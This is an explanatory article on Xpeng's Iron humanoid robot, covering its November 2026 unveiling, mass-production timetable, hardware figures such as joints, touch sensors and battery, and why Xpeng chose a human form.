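# Xpeng's Iron humanoid robot: the November 2026 unveiling and the plans for mass production and home use

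## What did Xpeng announce in November 2026?

Xpeng is an electric car maker based in Guangzhou, in southern China. On 25 November 2026, at the company's yearly AI Day, its chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng (He is the family name), presented the production version of Iron, a humanoid robot. A humanoid robot has a head, a trunk, two arms and two legs, and is meant to work in places designed for people. Xpeng's release, which appeared in German as *XPENG stellt die Turing Physical AI Architecture vor* (2026), announced the robot alongside a new common design for cars and robots, the Turing Physical AI Architecture, or VLA 3.0. "Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a car or a robot.

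He Xiaopeng's reason for building robots is partly defensive. At AI Day, he said the biggest threat to car makers will most likely come from companies that master robotics first and then turn to cars, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The other reason is that Xpeng can reuse its work on cars. Its cars and robots share computing resources, data systems and control technology, according to Monika's *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (2026), and the company expects its experience of testing and manufacturing cars to carry over as well. That is plausible for chips and factories but less so for hands, which cars don't have, and He Xiaopeng conceded at the same event that Iron's hand skills are at an early stage.

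Xpeng says the robot follows eight years of development and eight generations of prototypes, including four-legged machines. He Xiaopeng said that spending on robot research in 2026 is approaching 3 billion yuan (roughly US$450 million) and that nearly 10,000 people from the car business support the work. Many of them probably work on it only part-time. At the previous AI Day, in November 2025, Xpeng showed an earlier Iron together with a self-driving taxi, a driving model and flying vehicles. CGTN's *Chinese EV maker XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid* (2025) reported that the company promised to mass-produce all of them.

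### Some terms

Xpeng says Iron has 76 degrees of freedom across its whole body. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. The human neck, for example, has three because it can nod, turn, and tilt towards a shoulder.

Xpeng says Iron has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points, which are spots on the robot's surface that register contact or pressure. People rely on the same sense when they automatically tighten their grip on a slipping glass.

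Iron has three Turing chips, which Xpeng designed itself. The company rates them at a combined 2,250 TOPS, or trillion operations per second. If everyone on Earth did one sum per second, they would need about three days to match one second of work at that rate. TOPS measures peak speed on the simple, low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, and the chips may run well below that peak in everyday use.

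A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements. For example, given a picture of a table and the instruction "put the cup on the tray", it outputs a sequence of arm and finger movements. In a car, it outputs steering, braking and acceleration. Xpeng's second-generation model, VLA 2.0, already runs in cars on the road.

Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot remotely. In any robot demonstration, an operator backstage may be controlling a machine that appears to act on its own. In a September article about Iron, CleanTechnica (2026) noted that earlier robot demonstrations had tended to rely on some remote control or pre-programmed motion.

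Almost every figure about Iron comes from Xpeng. Press accounts from November repeat the same numbers, often in the same words, and cite no outside measurement. Reporters could observe for themselves only what the robots did in front of them in Guangzhou on two days that month.

### AI Day, 25 November

Iron walked on stage before more than 2,000 people at Xpeng's eighth AI Day, which had the theme "Origin", and opened its speech with a joke. According to 新京报's *小鹏机器人IRON可对话，能中英文演讲* (2026), a short report from a Beijing newspaper, the robot said it was a little nervous on such a large stage, but nobody would notice because it doesn't have a blushing function yet. It gave the speech partly in Chinese and partly in English.

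An audience member asked whether He Xiaopeng or the robot was cleverer. The reply diplomatically described He as the master who designs a precision machine and the robot as the one that carries out the work, each with its own strengths. *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also covers a live exchange between the robot and the company's chairman. These accounts don't make clear how much of the talk was scripted, so it is weak evidence of what the robot can do unaided.

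It is also uncertain how many robots Xpeng had in the hall. The company's Chinese announcement, available in TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), gives no number, and reports from the day describe a single robot on stage.

He Xiaopeng pitched Iron as a "qualified working partner", not a giant toy that goes back to the warehouse after the show. Xpeng plans to use the robot first as a shopping guide and tour guide, and later for staff training, livestreaming and hosting events. According to *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (Adorno, 2026), the company intends it to supplement human workers, not replace them. Xpeng will also open a platform where partners can adapt the robot's existing skills or develop new ones for a particular job, and it intends to charge for both the robot and software subscriptions.

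In the same presentation, Xpeng acknowledged some of Iron's limitations. These admissions deserve more trust than the selling points because Xpeng had no commercial reason to volunteer them. Iron tolerates splashes but not rain, and for now it suits stable, repetitive tasks. He Xiaopeng told the audience that it "certainly won't be a perfect employee" and that it would gain new abilities after delivery through over-the-air software updates.

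Iron was one of many announcements, and most of the others concerned cars. The Turing Physical AI Architecture splits the work of a car or robot into layers, from reasoning about a goal down to real-time control of the motors, with the VLA 2.0 model in the middle. Xpeng said that software agents now run the training cycle of the newest VLA 2.0 version by themselves, making training 10 to 12 times faster. The company also credits the model with "recursive self-evolution". This is a big claim, since the term is close to the one AI researchers use for AI that builds better AI, but the only measure Xpeng gave for it was the gain in training speed.

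For drivers, Xpeng announced a function that adjusts how strongly the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator, depending on the traffic ahead. This slowing returns energy to the battery. Xpeng measured 12.4% more usable range in congested city traffic, but it compared the function with a car that had energy recovery switched off, which makes the gain look larger than it would against an ordinary setting. The first cars are due to receive the function in December 2026. Xpeng also plans to send a smaller version of VLA 2.0 that month to cars that run on two Nvidia Orin-X chips instead of Xpeng's own. Engineers make this version by training a compact model to imitate the full one, a method called distillation.

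Another update raises the charging rate of batteries already in customers' cars from 5C to 6C without changing the hardware. A battery would charge fully in an hour at 1C, so in theory the update cuts a full charge from twelve minutes to ten. Xpeng also presented a collision-avoidance system that coordinates the brakes, steering and suspension to avoid hazards from every side.

Xpeng reported that it had begun carrying passengers in robotaxi tests with nobody in the driver's seat. It plans a demonstration service in selected areas by the end of 2026 and a purpose-built robotaxi, the YOYO-01, in 2027. Xpeng wants to supply the vehicles and technology and have partners run the fleets. The public can now take test rides with its driver-assistance system in Paris, and the first European deliveries should follow in the first half of 2027. Xpeng's flying-car business has completed certification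 test flights.

### The Guangzhou motor show, 27 November

Two days later, Xpeng put eight Iron robots on its stand at the city's international motor show to welcome visitors, lead tours and explain the cars (Monika, 2026, *XPENG showcases eight IRON robots at Auto Guangzhou*). The robots converse using a system called IRON VLM, which combines sight, sound and context. Xpeng says it handles more than ten languages and can draw on the internet and a local memory for product information.

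One Iron also hosted Xpeng's press conference, as He Xiaopeng had promised at AI Day. IT之家's *小鹏IRON人形机器人11月27日主持2026广州车展发布会* (2026) described the plan as an industry first. Motorionline's *XPENG IRON conduce la conferenza stampa di Guangzhou 2026* (2026) called it the first time anywhere that a humanoid robot had led a car maker's press conference. Xpeng's announcements at the conference included a new research centre in Hong Kong for robotics and general intelligence, which will recruit internationally and work with the city's universities.

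Xpeng's publicity described the eight robots as formally "on duty", but their appearance was not a commercial deployment, according to a Southern Metropolis Daily article available as 东方财富网's *人形机器人成小鹏汽车广州车展“主角* (2026). He Xiaopeng told the newspaper's reporter that day that the main purpose was to test and refine the product in real conditions and to get the researchers out of the laboratory. A motor-show stand is a fair place for that because it has noise, crowds and unpredictable questions, although Xpeng controls the stand and has its own engineers nearby.

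### The schedule

Xpeng gave its timetable at AI Day and extended it at the motor show:

- **January 2027:** hardware mass production begins. This is Xpeng's phrase for series assembly of the robot's body, before the robot goes on sale.
- **First quarter of 2027:** trial work as shopping guides in some of Xpeng's own stores in China. The company speaks of an "internship".
- **Second quarter of 2027:** official launch.
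- **Second half of 2027:** global sales.

At the Guangzhou motor show, Xpeng said the second-quarter launch is for business customers, according to 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026). A private buyer should therefore not expect to order an Iron in the spring. The global launch will also start with businesses, with the first batch going to car dealerships, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026).

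The timetable that Xpeng published at the motor show is later than the year-end target it gave in September, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026) pointed out. The timetable ends with global sales and gives no date for use in homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reported that Xpeng plans to send about 98% of production to commercial partners.

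## How is Iron's body built, and what do its figures mean?

The Iron robot that Xpeng plans to put in its stores in early 2027 is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, about the build of a slim adult. *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the most detailed description of its body. Most of Xpeng's numbers are counts (of joints, sensors or cameras) or best-case values, which are useful for understanding what kind of machine Iron is but much less useful for judging how well it works.

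Even the reported height and weight vary by source. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* gives 173 cm and 65 kg. The article draws on conversations with Xpeng staff at a Berlin trade fair in September 2026. Xpeng may have made the robot 3 kg lighter by November, or its staff in Berlin may have used older figures.

### Skeleton, padding and skin

Xpeng builds Iron's skeleton from high-strength steel and a magnesium-aluminium alloy. Steel is strong, but light alloys weigh roughly a quarter to a third as much for the same volume, so engineers usually keep steel for small parts under heavy load, such as shafts, and use light alloys for the bigger pieces. The reports don't give the share of each material in Iron.

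Weight matters most far from the trunk. If an arm weighs 3 kg and its centre of mass is 30 cm from the shoulder, holding it straight out with an empty hand takes a turning force of 3 × 9.8 × 0.3, or about 9 newton-metres (Nm). A 1 kg parcel held 60 cm from the shoulder adds about 6 Nm. Extra weight in the forearm and hand therefore requires stronger motors and uses more battery charge, so Xpeng's claim that the light skeleton helps the robot run longer is reasonable. The AI Day figures don't include how much Iron can lift, which would be more useful to an employer than the name of the alloy.

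Xpeng's "flexible muscles" are a layer of padding. Electric motors in the joints move the robot, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that the padding pulls on the limbs as human muscle does. It covers the whole body and varies in softness, from fairly soft buttocks to areas that give firmer support. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* describes the exterior as a fully enclosed flexible lattice, which Xpeng says balances a human appearance with physical safety. A lattice is an open mesh of thin struts, like the soles of some running shoes. Thinner struts or wider gaps make it softer, so designers can vary the softness without changing the material. In a collision, the mesh compresses and spreads the force over a larger area and a longer time. How much force it absorbs depends on its thickness and stiffness, which Xpeng's figures don't include.

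The skin goes over the padding and covers the joints, so fewer mechanical parts are exposed. He Xiaopeng told Adorno that dressing the robot could block sensors, dull its sense of touch and interfere with cooling. A thick built-in covering raises some of the same problems, because the motors still have to shed heat and the touch sensors still have to detect contact through it. *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, lists the covering, the hands, the miniature joints and the finger wiring as parts for which the car industry offers no experience.

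### Motors and gears

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A robot's joint needs to turn slowly with a lot of force, so an actuator combines a motor with gears that reduce the speed and increase the force. With a 100:1 gear, the motor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets a hundred times the motor's turning force, minus losses to friction.

XPENG (2025) credited the human size of the 2025 robot's hand to "the industry's smallest" harmonic joint. Such a joint uses a harmonic drive, a compact gear in which a motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug presses the cup's teeth into those of a rigid ring at two opposite places. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug turns the cup backward by two teeth, or one hundredth of a turn. One small gear can thus replace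 several ordinary ones, with almost no play. The drawbacks are price, friction and fatigue in the metal cup, which bends at every turn. Descriptions of the 2026 hand don't mention the harmonic joint, so it is unclear whether Xpeng kept it.

For the arms, Xpeng developed a force-controlled joint module smaller than a cola can. 智东西 reports that the module can sense turning forces below 0.03 Nm. At a hand 60 cm from the shoulder, this corresponds to a push of 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a sheet of A4 paper. Detecting such a light touch in a moving arm would be impressive, because the control software must accurately subtract the turning force from the arm's own weight, which is 300 times larger in the example above. The sensitivity figure doesn't show how strong the module is, and the reports give no maximum turning force.

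Xpeng says key parts such as the legs, feet and hands went through more than ten million tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026). That number could be the total across many parts and many samples, in which case no single leg came close to ten million strides. If one leg did take ten million strides, at one per second, it walked for almost 2,800 hours, or close to a year of eight-hour days. That would be a respectable result for a shop guide, which stands still for much of its shift.

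### Counting the joints

Xpeng has published part of the split behind the 76 degrees of freedom. The neck has three, the hips and waist share nine, and each hand has 21. The remainder is simple arithmetic:

76 − 3 − 9 − (2 × 21) = 22

These 22 degrees of freedom have to cover both arms and the legs below the hips. Any finer split is inference. A human-like hip moves in three ways, so two hips would take six of the nine and leave three for the waist. A knee needs one degree of freedom and a robot's ankle usually has two, so both legs would take six of the 22 and leave eight for each arm. Most robot arms modelled on the human arm have seven: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. The eighth could be a shrug, which would fit the "agile shoulders" that Monika, in *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*, noted in the 2025 version. Xpeng's figures would also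 fit a movable toe section in each foot and seven degrees of freedom in each arm.

More than half of Iron's joints (42 of 76) are in its hands, which matters when interpreting Xpeng's claim that the robot has over twice the industry's average number of degrees of freedom. A robot that matched Iron everywhere else but had two simple grippers that only open and close would have just 36 degrees of freedom.

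虎嗅's *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产* (2026) reported that He Xiaopeng likes to compare the robot with a car, which by his count has at most three or four degrees of freedom. Each added joint multiplies the number of possible postures. If every joint had just ten positions, three joints would allow a thousand postures, and 76 would allow a number with 77 digits. Most of those postures are useless and many would make the robot fall over, so the control system has to find good ones many times a second. A high count therefore makes the robot more mobile but harder to control. A buyer also can't tell from the count how far, how fast or how strongly any joint moves, so a robot with fewer but better joints could be the more capable worker.

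### Hands

Iron's hand is about the size of an adult man's. Its 21 degrees of freedom match a common model of the human hand, which gives four to each finger and five to the thumb and leaves out the wrist. In that model, the knuckle at the base of a finger bends and moves sideways, and the two joints beyond it only bend. On paper, then, Iron's hand can form nearly every shape a human hand can.

It is unclear from the count how many of the joints have their own motor. Many robot hands link neighbouring joints so that one motor bends two of them, which saves space and weight. Human finger joints are linked in a similar way, and most people can't bend the last joint of a finger without bending the one before it. People also have a big advantage in strength because large muscles in the forearm pull on their fingers through tendons, whereas a motor inside the hand has to fit into a finger or the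 palm. The reports from AI Day give neither the grip strength nor the speed of Iron's fingers.

Xpeng says the hand can do 33 types of operation, such as pinching, twisting, rubbing, pushing and inserting. According to 智东西, it can pick up crisps and take out eggs. Both break easily, so they are sensible tests of gentle handling. The list doesn't include success rates. A hand that fails to insert a plug one time in ten can still fairly claim "inserting" as a skill, but it would be frustrating to work with. At AI Day, He Xiaopeng said that Iron can't yet use very many tools.

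Other makers have not solved the problem either, and the industry has not settled on a design for robot hands, as 虎嗅 pointed out in September. It puts hands at about 25% of a humanoid robot's hardware cost and joint modules at about 50%. The site suspects that Xpeng chose shop guiding partly to limit use of the hands, because a guide mostly walks, talks and gestures. That seems right to me given the schedule. He Xiaopeng's own explanation is that demand for guides is clear and showrooms are controlled places, but both could be true.

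Xpeng also keeps the palms at a temperature between 25 and 40 °C. Warm palms do nothing for the grip and presumably serve handshakes.

### Feet

Iron wears shoes with a wave pattern in the rubber soles, meant for carpet, tiles and fairly smooth floors. Xpeng puts the noise of its steps on stage at about 52 decibels, but the reports don't give the distance at which this was measured. Distance matters because in open space the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A reading of 52 decibels at one metre would be quieter than normal conversation, but the same reading at four metres would mean about 64 decibels at one metre, which is louder.

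Iron's top speed is about 2 metres per second (7.2 km/h), according to Live Science. This is a very brisk walking pace, faster than it needs to move in a showroom. Iron can also climb stairs and slopes.

Xpeng covers parts of Iron's body, including the feet, with touch sensors. Pressure sensors in the sole help a robot balance by locating the point where its weight rests. When that point nears the edge of the foot, the robot is close to tipping and has to step or shift its trunk.

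### Cameras, ultrasound and microphones

Iron has four cameras, one ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones. Xpeng advertises "720-degree" perception, which only means perception in all directions. The number is probably the sum of 360 degrees horizontally and 360 degrees vertically, a common way of marketing panoramic cameras in China.

The robot uses a pair of cameras to find the edges and heights of steps. Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different places in their images, and this shift (the disparity) gives the distance:

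distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity

If two cameras are 6 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels (values chosen only for illustration), an object one metre away shifts by 60 pixels between their images, and an error of one pixel changes the distance estimate by less than 2 cm. At four metres the shift is only 15 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by almost 30 cm. A pair of cameras can therefore measure the distance to the next stair very well but the distance across a hall poorly. The spacing, resolution and low-light performance of Iron's cameras would show how far away it can measure distance reliably, but the published list contains only the number of cameras.

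Iron covers the area behind it with a rear camera and an ultrasonic sensor, which sends out a click too high for people to hear and times the echo. It locates a speaker by comparing when the sound reaches each of its microphones. Xpeng says Iron can converse with people up to about 5 metres away. This is harder in a noisy showroom than on a stage, where one person speaks at a time.

He Xiaopeng told reporters in September that slightly adjusting the head camera's field of view affects the settings for shaking hands, bowing and using the hands, according to 虎嗅. The control system relies on the camera to guide the rest of the body, so engineers can't easily improve one part on its own, which is awkward for a company about to freeze a design for production.

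### Touch

The reports on Iron don't specify which type of touch sensor it uses. Most touch sensors turn pressure into an electrical signal. In a resistive sensor, pressing squeezes a soft material, which makes it conduct better. In a capacitive sensor, pressing brings two small plates closer together, which increases the charge they can hold. Other designs track the movement of a tiny magnet or use a camera to film the inside of a soft fingertip.

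An object begins to slip when the sideways force on it exceeds the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. A 60 g egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. Two fingers holding it from the sides must each press with at least 0.6 newtons if the coefficient is 0.5, or 1.5 newtons if the egg is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2. A robot that senses only how hard it presses can't tell that the egg is about to slide. It needs sensors that also measure sideways force, or ones fast enough to detect the small vibrations when sliding starts.

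Xpeng appears to use both simple and more capable sensors. 智东西 mentions "one-dimensional and three-dimensional" sensing with a resolution down to 1 mm, which probably means that some points register only direct pressure and others also register sideways force. The article doesn't give the number of each. It is also inconsistent about how far the work has got. It describes the robot as sensing pressure, friction and slip and adjusting its grasp, but later lists those same qualities, along with impact and shifts in the centre of gravity, as subjects of current development.

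The headline figures are more than 1,500 sensing points and over 80% coverage of key areas (the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet). A person of Iron's height and weight has about 1.7 square metres of skin. If 1,500 points were spread evenly over that area, each would cover about 11 square centimetres and neighbouring points would be more than 3 cm apart. At a spacing of 1 mm, 1,500 points would cover only 15 square centimetres, roughly the pads of a few fingers. The 1 mm figure can therefore apply only to small patches, most likely the fingertips, unless software estimates positions between the points. For comparison, the palm side of one human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, by a widely used estimate.

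"Coverage" is even less informative. One large pad across the thigh could cover 80% of it and still report only that something, somewhere, is pressing on the leg. This may be perfectly adequate for noticing a bump against a table. It would be useless for finding a button. To judge the system, an engineer would want the following for each part of the body:

- **Resolution:** how precisely the sensors locate a contact.
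- **Force range:** the lightest touch they register and the strongest they can measure.
- **Speed:** how quickly a reading reaches the controller, since a slipping glass is gone in a fraction of a second.
- **Durability:** whether the readings stay accurate after months of handshakes under a layer of skin.

The AI Day figures answer only part of the question about resolution.

He Xiaopeng seems well aware of the gap. At AI Day he argued that touch is the robot's core sense for understanding the world, because sight and hearing miss much of what happens in physical contact. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that in early December he named tactile perception as the main remaining technical challenge. That assessment is consistent with his comments about the hands and is a better guide to the state of the robot than the 1,500 figure.

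### Battery

A lithium-ion cell stores and releases energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes through an electrolyte, which in ordinary cells is a flammable liquid. A solid-state cell uses a solid electrolyte instead, such as a ceramic or a polymer. This lowers the risk of fire and can allow electrodes that hold more energy for their weight. However, a solid electrolyte is hard to keep in contact with the electrodes, because it must be pressed against them, cannot fill gaps as a liquid does, and the electrodes swell and shrink with each charge. Some makers therefore keep a little liquid in the cell. Engineers call such cells semi-solid, but advertisers do not always distinguish them from solid-state cells.

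It is unclear whether Iron's battery is fully solid. In November 2025, Xpeng called it "all-solid-state", and TechNode reported the company's claim that no humanoid robot had used such a battery before. The reports from November 2026 omit the word "all", as does Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which covers a conference talk in October by Gu Jie, an Xpeng vice-president. The omission could be shorthand, or the design could have changed on the way to production. Xpeng has not described the electrolyte, so the pack may contain some liquid.

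Gu Jie said the battery withstands impact tests and a nail driven through it. The nail test is severe because it short-circuits the cell from inside, which can start a fire in a cell with a liquid electrolyte.

Xpeng puts the battery's energy density above 300 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), but its comparisons with ordinary batteries are inconsistent. At AI Day, the company claimed 30% more energy at the same weight, which implies about 230 Wh/kg for an ordinary battery. In October, Gu Jie claimed 30% less weight and 30% more capacity. If both hold at once, the new battery stores almost 1.9 times (1.3 ÷ 0.7) as much energy per kilogram, which implies only about 160 Wh/kg for the ordinary one. The lower value would suit a complete battery pack and the higher one a good single cell. A pack stores less energy per kilogram because its casing, wiring and often cooling add weight but store nothing.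 Modern Robotics & A.I., citing the car news site CnEVPost, applies the 300 Wh/kg figure to the pack, which would be a strong result. For a single cell, it would be good but less remarkable.

The reports don't give the battery's capacity or weight, and neither can be worked out from energy density alone. If Iron used 400 watts on average (an invented figure), 1.5 hours of work would take 600 watt-hours, and at 300 Wh/kg the battery would weigh 2 kg. Recharging it in 20 minutes would take 1,800 watts, about as much as a kettle uses. At any consumption, the charger has to deliver at least 4.5 times the robot's average working power, because 20 minutes of charging must supply 90 minutes of work.

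### How many hours a day could it work?

Xpeng says Iron can work around the clock, charging itself while it stands or sits. It also says that 20 minutes of charging gives 1.5 hours of work. One cycle thus lasts 110 minutes, of which the robot works 90:

90 ÷ 110 ≈ 82%

Over a 10-hour shop day, this comes to about 8.2 hours of work, or 8.3 if the robot starts fully charged. Over 24 hours the figure is 19.6, so a robot running "around the clock" still spends about 4.4 hours a day not working. A shop that wants a guide on the floor at all times needs a second robot, and a large site would need 11 robots to keep nine at work.

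These are upper limits because they leave out the walk to the charger, failed docking attempts, queues when several robots share a charger, and faults. Losing five minutes in each cycle would reduce the working share to 78%. But a robot that charges while standing might still be able to answer questions, which is much of a guide's job.

The quoted 1.5 hours must also depend on what the robot does. Walking up and down stairs uses far more energy than standing and talking, and in the reports from AI Day, Xpeng doesn't specify a task for the figure. It is also unclear whether 20 minutes fills the battery, so a full charge may last longer than 1.5 hours. At this rate, a robot that works 10-hour days all year charges about 2,000 times, and fast charging tends to age batteries. Xpeng's published figures don't include the capacity left after 2,000 charges, which will affect the cost of running Iron.

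### How the figures changed from 2024 to 2026

Xpeng showed the first Iron in November 2024. Hilotin's *Meet ‘Iron’* listed it at 5 feet 10 inches and 70 kg, with more than 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom. An undated XPENG factsheet, probably for the same version, gives the hands "22 movable degrees of freedom" but doesn't specify whether this means one hand or both. The height and weight below for the 2025 version come from a picture caption in Live Science.

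| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 178 cm | 168 cm | 170 cm |
| Weight | 70 kg | 65 kg | 62 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 200 (claimed) | 82 | 76 |
| Of these, in each hand | 22 (possibly both hands together) | 22 | 21 |
| Outside the hands | unclear | 38 | 34 |
| Computing power | Turing chip, total unclear | 2,250 TOPS (3,000 in Xpeng's release) | 2,250 TOPS |

The 3,000 TOPS listed for Iron in Xpeng's 2025 release is probably a mistake. The same release lists 3,000 TOPS for the four Turing chips in a robotaxi, or 750 per chip. At that rate, Iron's three chips total 2,250 TOPS, the figure Electrek (2025) reported for the robot.

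The fall from 200 degrees of freedom to 82 probably reflects a change in counting. AAP's *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, a company release, gave the first Iron 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom. Most motorised joints have one degree of freedom and a ball joint, like the human hip, has three, so even 60 ball joints would provide only 180. The 2025 version still had more than 60 joints, according to TechNode (2025), so the robot is very unlikely to have lost over half of its mobility in a year. Xpeng must have counted something else in 2024, or counted wrongly, and the available accounts don't explain which.

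The drop from 82 to 76 is different because both numbers fit the usual definition. Live Science attributes 82 to the prototype and 76 to the production version. The two hands lost one degree of freedom each, and the rest of the body lost four. Xpeng's co-president, Brian Gu, told Adorno that the robot "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body", and Adorno gives cost and ease of scaling up as the reasons for the plainer design. Removing joints would also lower the cost and make scaling up easier, since each joint removed saves a motor, a gear and some wiring, and leaves one less part to break. The four lost from the rest of the body may have been in the flexible spine, which Xpeng advertised in 2025 but the 2026 descriptions don't mention, though this is a guess.

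## Why does Iron look so human, and why did some find it "ominous"?

Xpeng's first robots had four legs, which the company considered more stable. It switched to two in 2023 because staff believed AI had become good enough to keep a two-legged robot upright, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xpeng bets on Iron humanoid robot as it widens AI strategy*, a summary of an Economist podcast from May 2026.

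He Xiaopeng gave three reasons for Iron's human form in an interview after the November 2025 AI Day, which KrASIA published as *Xpeng's next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*: the best training data come from the human world, homes and factories are built for people, and consumers relate emotionally to humanlike machines. Each reason supports a different part of the robot's design, so a buyer could accept one and still prefer a machine with wheels or simple grippers.

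### Training data

A neural network learns from examples how to move a robot, and the largest source of examples is recordings of people. Software can convert a recorded human movement into the robot's joint angles fairly directly if the robot has a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist where a person has them.

Xpeng taught Iron to walk by copying human movement. According to the company, its engineers recorded the gait of human models, including the sway of the body and the rhythm of the shoulders. An algorithm then adapted the recordings to the robot's body so that its feet wouldn't slip and its limbs wouldn't collide. The robot then practised in simulation through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good results. This produced the catwalk strut that made the 2025 version famous. It is good evidence that a human shape makes human movement easier to copy, although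 a robot on wheels wouldn't need to walk.

The argument is weaker for hands, which matter more than gait in most jobs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that video leaves out touch, which people depend on when they handle things. A film of someone cracking an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. He Xiaopeng's own view that touch is the robot's core sense supports Brooks's point.

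A robot also doesn't need five fingers to learn from people. Chi and colleagues, in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), recorded people doing tasks with a hand-held gripper, then used the recordings to train robot arms with matching grippers. Xpeng's cars likewise learn from human driving without having arms or legs. The recorded movements have to suit the machine, and giving it a human body is only one way to achieve that.

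### Places made for people

Stairs, door handles and shelves suit a body of human size and reach. A robot with that body can use them as they are, and in principle it can move from one job to another. Shigeki Sugano, a Japanese robotics professor, argues for human-shaped robots in Red Hat's podcast *Robot as Humanoid*, but its introduction warns that the most efficient design often isn't the most humanlike.

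Wheels are the obvious alternative to legs. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright with its motors off, whereas a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. Iron's legs take about 12 of its 76 degrees of freedom, by the split estimated earlier, and on a flat floor two driven wheels could replace both legs. The main drawback is that a wheeled robot can't climb stairs. That matters a lot in a house with two floors, but Iron's first workplace is a car showroom, where the floor has to be level enough to roll the cars in. Many other public buildings have ramps and lifts for wheelchair users. Brooks expects machines sold as "humanoids" to end up with wheels and, in many cases, two-fingered grippers.

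Fewer fingers would also save money. In early 2025 the Chinese maker Unitree charged $16,000 for its G1 humanoid with three-finger hands and $21,000, or 31% more, with five-finger hands, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. The extra fingers may be worth the price for a robot that has to use scissors or type, but they add little to a robot guide that mainly points at cars.

He Xiaopeng's argument is weakest for factories, which he named as places built for people but which Xpeng has since turned away from. RoboHorizon's *XPeng's IRON Robot* (2025) reports that, after trials, the company concluded that using Iron to tighten screws didn't pay because its hands were expensive and wore out. RoboHorizon is not a strong source, but InsideEVs' *Xpeng Is Running Tesla's Playbook For World Domination*, by a reporter who visited the headquarters, also reports that Xpeng didn't consider the robot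 viable in factories.

When Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots, heard that Tesla had two humanoids working in its factory, he asked whether a robot arm wouldn't do the job better (HRI Podcast, *The New Humanoids*, 2024). For one fixed task it usually would, because a factory can usually arrange the workstation around the machine. The human shape is worth its extra cost only where the tasks vary and nobody can change the building, which describes a home much better than a production line.

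### Emotional appeal

He Xiaopeng's third argument is commercial. If people like humanlike robots, Xpeng sells more of them, which lowers the cost of making each robot, and the resulting lower prices attract more buyers. *Chinese company Xpeng brings Asimov robots into mass production* (Pape, 2025) reports that he said in his 2025 keynote that robots must look as familiar as possible for people to accept them. In a machine translation of the article, he sums up the approach as "We don't make robots, we make people".

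He has also said that concern about ageing and family care, heightened by his father's illness, drew him to humanoids. He says skin and muscles suit close work with people better than something that feels like steel armour. That is a fair argument for padding, but padding doesn't require a human shape.

The acceptance argument also doesn't explain the body Xpeng chose in 2025, which had breasts, wide hips and a fashion model's walk. InsideEVs found that the development team had no good answer when asked about it. Engineers were franker with Adorno, who reports that they wanted the robot to be "provocative" and get people talking. BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin, Custom Body, And 2026 Release* (2025) described the robot as having "arguably more curves than a robot needs".

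In 2025 He Xiaopeng imagined buyers choosing a robot's sex, hair length and clothing as they choose a car's colour and interior, according to Hughes (2025), in *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*. A year later Xpeng chose a plainer body for the production version, partly to cut costs. But removing the curves just before the launch also suggests that Xpeng didn't consider them essential to people accepting the robot.

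### The suspected person inside

When Iron debuted on a catwalk on 5 November 2025, many viewers were convinced they were watching a woman in a suit. Tesla had already used an actor in a bodysuit to play its planned humanoid in 2021, as Notebookcheck recalled. *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (newmobility.news, 2025) reports that some people thought they could see ears under Iron's fabric. These may have been the microphones in the robot's head.

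The rumour trended on the Chinese social network Weibo, and He Xiaopeng answered it the next morning with a video. According to KMJournal, he unzipped the robot's back to show the machinery, and pointed out the sound of the cooling fans and the size of its hands, which he said ruled out a human wearer. He said his team had called him in early to film it because they felt "quite wronged" (Abhishek, 2025, *XPENG's Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn't Human*).

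The video didn't settle the matter, so Xpeng cut the robot open in front of an audience that evening. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reports that the company decided to do so an hour beforehand and had never cut the covering with the power on. According to Kinghorn's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot is in fact not a person*, He Xiaopeng first apologised to the robot. Staff then cut through the fabric and padding on one leg to expose the metal joints, and Iron walked across the stage again.

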